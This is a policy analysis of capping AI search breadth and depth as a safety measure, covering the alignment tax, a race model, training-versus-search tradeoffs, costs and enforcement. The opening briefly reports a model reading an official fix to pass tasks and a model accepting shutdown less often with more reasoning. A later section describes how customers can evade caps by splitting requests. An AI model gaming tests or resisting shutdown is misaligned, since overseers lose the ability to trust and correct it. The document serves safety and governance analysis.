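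Caps on breadth and depth also protect against different things. Making n attempts can multiply the chance of an outcome by at most n, whereas more depth changes the chance on each attempt. With one attempt at each setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was almost five times as likely to read the official fix at the highest effort as at low effort, so a cap on n would not have prevented the increase. Gema and colleagues found a similar shift in what a model says about being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with a lot, though the other two models they discuss did not become less accepting. If a developer tests a system at low depth and then lets it think for longer after release, the tests do not cover the system that people will use.

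## How competition treats a cap

Each developer decides how far its own systems may search. If a cap makes one developer's product better, rivals have a reason to copy it. If the cap stops the product from doing tasks that customers would pay for, those customers can move to a rival with a looser limit.

### Caps that firms adopt anyway

If answers get worse after 20 candidates, a company that stops at 20 sells better answers at a lower cost, so no regulator has to require the cap. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* uses "No Tax" for the general case, in which making a system safe loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version.

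The tax can be negative. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote while working at OpenAI, gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Human evaluators preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of OpenAI's customers chose the instruction-trained models, though no rule required them to.

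Customers have to notice the improvement, though. In the earlier example of a company with 100 bugs, a cap of ten programs per bug led to almost as many fixes as a cap of 200, but the looser cap produced much better test results. A buyer who compares vendors by test results will choose the vendor with the looser cap and get many more wrong programs. Until buyers find the wrong programs, a vendor can lose business over a cap that barely reduces true reward.

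Competition also gives firms no reason to prevent harm to outsiders. If a wide search occasionally returns a program that exposes other people's data, the harm may not affect the vendor or the buyer. A firm that maximises profit will therefore widen its search until it is near the performance peak, or stop sooner if computing is expensive. It will narrow the search to the safety peak only if a law, a liability claim or its own principles lead it to.

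### The tax on lost tasks

Leike divides the alignment tax into lost performance, the expense of developing the safer system, and the delay before release. For a cap, the tax is mainly lost performance, because a developer can impose one in an afternoon, although finding a good value for it may require many labelled answers.

Leike proposes to measure lost performance as a tax, meaning the extra computing that the safer model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned model's score. If the safer model must always draw two candidates where the unaligned model draws one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four candidates on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. By his own definition it should be 30%, because only three of the four candidates are extra.

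This measure doesn't work for a search cap, because the cap forbids the extra computing that the measure counts. A developer limited to sixteen candidates can't draw a seventeenth to make up for the limit. It has to train a better model, build a better checker, or lose the task. The size of the tax depends on how well these substitutes work.

Leike thinks that even a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, especially for models accessed through an API, because customers can switch easily. He points out that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which were more widely adopted, though he concedes that the products also differed in other ways.

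Leike expects much less pressure where AI systems do alignment research, since everyone gains from the results and there are no customers to lose. If the computing for such research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. He therefore thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for this work. Delay would still matter, because alignment research has to keep up with the models.

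### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of what happens when precautions slow a team down. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

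A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than letting another team win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

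s = μ/(en)

and teams choose full safety if this exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into the three formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
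|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In these examples, the risk rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. The risk is also higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, which surprised the researchers. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions.

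In the model, each unit of safety s reduces a team's lead by one unit. A cap may reduce it by less. If each unit of safety reduces the lead by only a fraction k of a unit, the same derivation gives s = μ/(k·e·n). Five hostile teams with μ = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2 when k is 1, but full safety when k is 0.2. On this extension, teams could keep a cap that barely reduces their lead in a race where they would abandon one that reduces it a lot.

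The model's assumptions suit a single decisive race better than a software market. It assumes that teams compete for one prize, choose their precautions once, and share every disaster equally. Real vendors sell for years and can lose customers when they fail. The model also treats s as the probability of avoiding disaster, whereas a cap on n only limits how much the search can multiply a risk already present in the policy.

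### What can replace search

A developer under a search cap can try to recover the lost performance through training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 neural networks by having them play against themselves, with a search of 64 positions before each move. On a nine-by-nine board, he then let the trained networks search between 1 and 512 positions.

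Ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much search, down to a search of one position. At that rate, a developer who halves the search needs about 1.8 times the training compute to keep the same strength, and one who cuts it from 64 positions to 16 needs a little over three times.

A player whose search is capped loses heavily if it gets no extra training. In the range where Jones found steady gains, a tenfold increase in training added about 500 points of Elo, a rating that predicts who wins. A fifteenfold cut in search should lower the rating by about the same amount, so the capped player would win roughly one game in twenty against an uncapped copy of the same network.

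Language models show a similar rate on at least one benchmark. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of models on graduate-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training computing needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while the others needed about 111,000. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (25-fold), but these two figures differ by a factor of 14, which is close to the figure for Hex.

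The two kinds of computing can replace each other only within limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off beyond some number of tokens, and that how well one kind replaces the other varies by task. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of conversations in which an agent uses tools, the smaller model gained more.

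Tasks whose answers can be checked reliably with little compute are the hardest case for a capped developer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces estimates from Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that a millionfold increase in sampling on such tasks can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training. A developer who allowed only one sample might therefore need a training run up to a thousand times as large, which nobody could afford.

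### A small model with 32 attempts

Extra search also lets a weaker rival catch up with a capped leader. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, with Tmax-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device. On TBLite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of single attempts and Tmax-9B in 55.1%. With 32 attempts per task, Tmax-9B succeeded at least once on 84.0% of tasks. On the harder TerminalBench 2.1, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts only matched GLM-5.2 with one, at about 62%.

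These figures assume that somebody can pick out the successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues tested this by giving models 32 attempts at each TBLite task, all by another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and asking them to choose one:

| Who chooses among the 32 attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| Perfect checker | 85.0% |

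On one TerminalBench task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in one of 32 attempts but judged 31 of them successful. Even when GLM-5.2 chose, the result fell short of the 72.8% it reaches with one attempt of its own. When choosing among attempts by Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2, the small models closed 22% to 47% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. At 47%, Tmax-9B would solve about 69% of TBLite tasks, still fewer than GLM-5.2 solves with a single attempt.

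A leader that caps its search is therefore most vulnerable to small rivals in areas such as programming, where tests can select the best answer. The leader's training advantage is much safer where a model has to judge the answers. The cap still lowers the leader's own score, because GLM-5.2 would have reached 92.0% with 32 attempts and a perfect checker.

### Agents that know their budget

Agents can also reduce the tax by using a limited budget better. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. At every turn, the prompt stated the total budget and the amount left, in steps, tokens or app calls.

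Even when told its budget, the larger agent, with 9 billion parameters, solved only 37% of tasks within 36 steps before training. Lamb and colleagues then compared ways of rewarding agents for staying within budget. One of the simplest, which gives no reward to any attempt that exceeds the budget, worked nearly as well as the more complex ones. The better schemes substantially raised success within budget, including at budgets not used in training and on a different benchmark.

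Related work suggests that developers have to teach this skill separately. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an agent's general strength and its ability to estimate the budget it still needs, and training improved that ability. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) describes a method that trains web-search agents to adapt to any limit on tool calls without retraining.

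Training recovers only part of the capability lost to a cap. In Lamb and colleagues' results, higher resource use still generally went with more solved tasks, at both model sizes and for all three kinds of budget.

Agents trained to respect a ten-step budget also fit more calls into each step. They made about 1.9 calls to the apps per step, while an agent trained only to solve the task made about one. Anyone who writes a rule about steps would have to expect that agents can make nearly twice as many calls within the same number of steps.

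Lamb and colleagues also found that agents learned better when training attempts that ran past the limit earned nothing than when the software cut them off at the limit. On average, the agents that could overrun trailed the best method at each budget by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for those that were cut off. A developer who wants the best performance under a cap therefore has a reason to let agents exceed it during training.

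### Search that moves into the model

A cap that applies only when customers use a system is open to the objection that developers can also use the results of search in training. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a developer lets a model search widely, trains a new model to give the same answers without searching, and repeats the process. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained this way, starting from a network that played random moves.

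After 40 days, the network with search had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search reached 3,055, about the level of a professional player. A ban on search during play would have left a strong player, because the network had learned much of what the search had found. But by the usual Elo formula, the 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win only about one game in 200,000 against the network with search.

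Training a model to imitate the results of a search weakens the protection that a cap gives against rare disasters. Suppose a policy produces a disaster once in a billion attempts, and a developer trains a new model to imitate the highest-scoring of every 1,000 attempts. If the checker gives disasters its highest score and the imitation is perfect, the new model produces a disaster about once in a million attempts before any search. With a cap of sixteen candidates, the chance of a disaster is then up to 16 in a million, instead of 16 in a billion. After another round of the same training, it is up to 1.6%. To keep the original guarantee, a developer would have to count all selection since the first policy, including selection during training.

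How much this matters depends on the checker and on how well the imitation works. If the checker is a proof assistant, the model trains almost entirely on valid proofs. Developers can also spend weeks inspecting training examples, while a deployed system chooses its answer in seconds or minutes. Ord wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet visibly made the repeated process work for language models, and that it might level off quickly.

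### Caps that customers can buy their way past

Most existing limits on search are there to save money. Each extra candidate costs money to compute, so developers sell search at different levels, such as the effort settings that Sun and colleagues tested. Ord notes that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that searched the most.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord explained that a developer pays for a larger training run mostly once, but pays for a wider search every time somebody uses the system.

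An earlier version of his report, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rough formula for the total computing:

total ≈ N·D + d·N·I

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of answers the system gives and I the number of tokens per answer. The formula leaves out the later stages of training. For a model of GPT-4's generation, the report suggests a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer.

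We can use these figures to compare two developers who want the same improvement. One searches fifteen times as much, and the other obeys a cap and trains with ten times as much computing. This exchange rate comes from Hex. The larger training run also makes the model about 3.2 times as big, so each answer takes 3.2 times as much computing. The table gives the total computing in units of the original training run.

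| Answers given | Original model | 15 times the search | 10 times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 2 | 16 | 13 |
| 100 billion | 11 | 151 | 42 |

The costs are equal at about 8 billion answers. Above that number, the developer who obeys the cap spends less for the same performance, so a mass-market chatbot could easily operate under a cap. Below it, obeying the cap costs more, and a small company with few customers may be unable to pay for the larger training run. The calculation also assumes that larger training runs still produce worthwhile improvements, but Ord wrote after reports that the leading developers were getting disappointing gains from them.

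A mathematician with one conjecture to prove can't make up for a search cap by training a bigger model. By Forethought's figures, a single answer could use trillions of tokens without noticeably raising the total computing for the model. A cap rules out such an answer for the mathematician, while the developer loses one sale.

A company that caps search to save money will lift the cap for any customer who pays more, but a safety cap has to hold for those customers too, because someone with a harmful purpose may need only a few very good answers. Ord gives the example of a thief who has stolen a model and wants information about chemical or biological weapons. The thief could not afford to run the model for millions of customers, but might be able to afford a huge search on a handful of questions.

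Limits set by price also loosen on their own as prices fall. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls by a median of 73-fold a year, though other ways of averaging give very different rates. A chip shortage is a similarly temporary limit. Ord points out that if each answer takes 100 times the search, the same chips can serve only 1% as many tasks, so a developer with too few chips will ration search until it has built more data centres.

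### What developers did under pressure in 2026

Developers' recent conduct offers some evidence about whether they will keep a safety measure that puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI paused a model built for long-running tasks and later brought it back with monitoring. Monitoring is an alternative to caps because, if it works, a developer can allow long attempts and still catch some of the harm.

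In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the public-capabilities case of the race model, in which a leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead.

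By September, some developers wanted to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators to work within the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

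These decisions all concern which models to train and release, not how many candidates or how much reasoning a released model may use, so they are only indirect evidence about search caps. They suggest that a developer will act alone when it has seen harm in its own systems, but that a promise that lets rivals get ahead is hard to keep unless they make a similar one.

### Who could check a shared cap

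In the race model, a shared rule can benefit every team, but it would need checking because each team could gain even more by secretly breaking it. Take five hostile teams with μ = 1 that know nothing about capabilities. If each follows its own interest, they all choose a safety level of 0.2 and each expects a payoff of 0.04. If all five agree on full safety, each expects 0.20. But a team that secretly lowers its level to 0.6 while the others comply wins about 60% of the time and expects 0.36, while the expected payoff of each of the others falls to 0.10.

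A cap is easy to cheat on because search leaves few traces outside the company that runs it. Governments can look for large training runs in the largest data centres, but Ord points out that developers can spread the computing for search across many sites. Developers can also search widely during training without outsiders knowing. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act requires oversight only when a company places a model on the market.

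Customers could evade a cap without the vendor's help. A company that wants best-of-1,000 can send the same request a thousand times and choose the winner with its own test suite. The vendor sees a thousand ordinary requests, or a hundred from each of ten accounts if the customer splits them up. If the model's weights are public, the company can run the model on its own machines, where no outsider sees the requests.

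Forethought also points out that a limit on search would be harder to define and enforce in law than existing thresholds for training compute, because the thresholds regulate dangerous objects and the limit would regulate how people use an object. Regulators would also have to choose a unit, and if they limited steps, agents like those in AppWorld could do more per step.

A rule that limits only training or only search also pushes developers towards the other. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers could then try to make up for smaller models with wider searches. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote the analysis on a fellowship at the institute, concludes that training limits remain useful because the gains from search level off. That gives some support to a rule on training, but not to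 one that limits only search.

Outside evaluators working inside a company, as Amodei proposed, could check compliance with a cap better than governments could. They could read the records of the company's own searches, including those in training, and check that the software enforces the cap. They would still miss selection by customers, and every major developer would have to admit them.

Without a cap, customers may run a model with a much larger search budget than evaluators used to test it. Suppose a model completes each of ten dangerous tasks once in 10,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts at each task has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. A customer who makes 30,000 attempts at each will probably complete nine or ten of them. Newer models often gain more from large budgets, so the gap between test results and real use may grow.

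Ord recommends that regulators judge models by what they can do with large search budgets, and reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take such budgets into account. A cap that everybody obeyed would make this easier, since evaluators could test at the budget customers get. They would also have to allow for customers who combine capped runs. If the cap is 100 attempts and a determined customer can afford 300 runs, the right test budget is 30,000 attempts.
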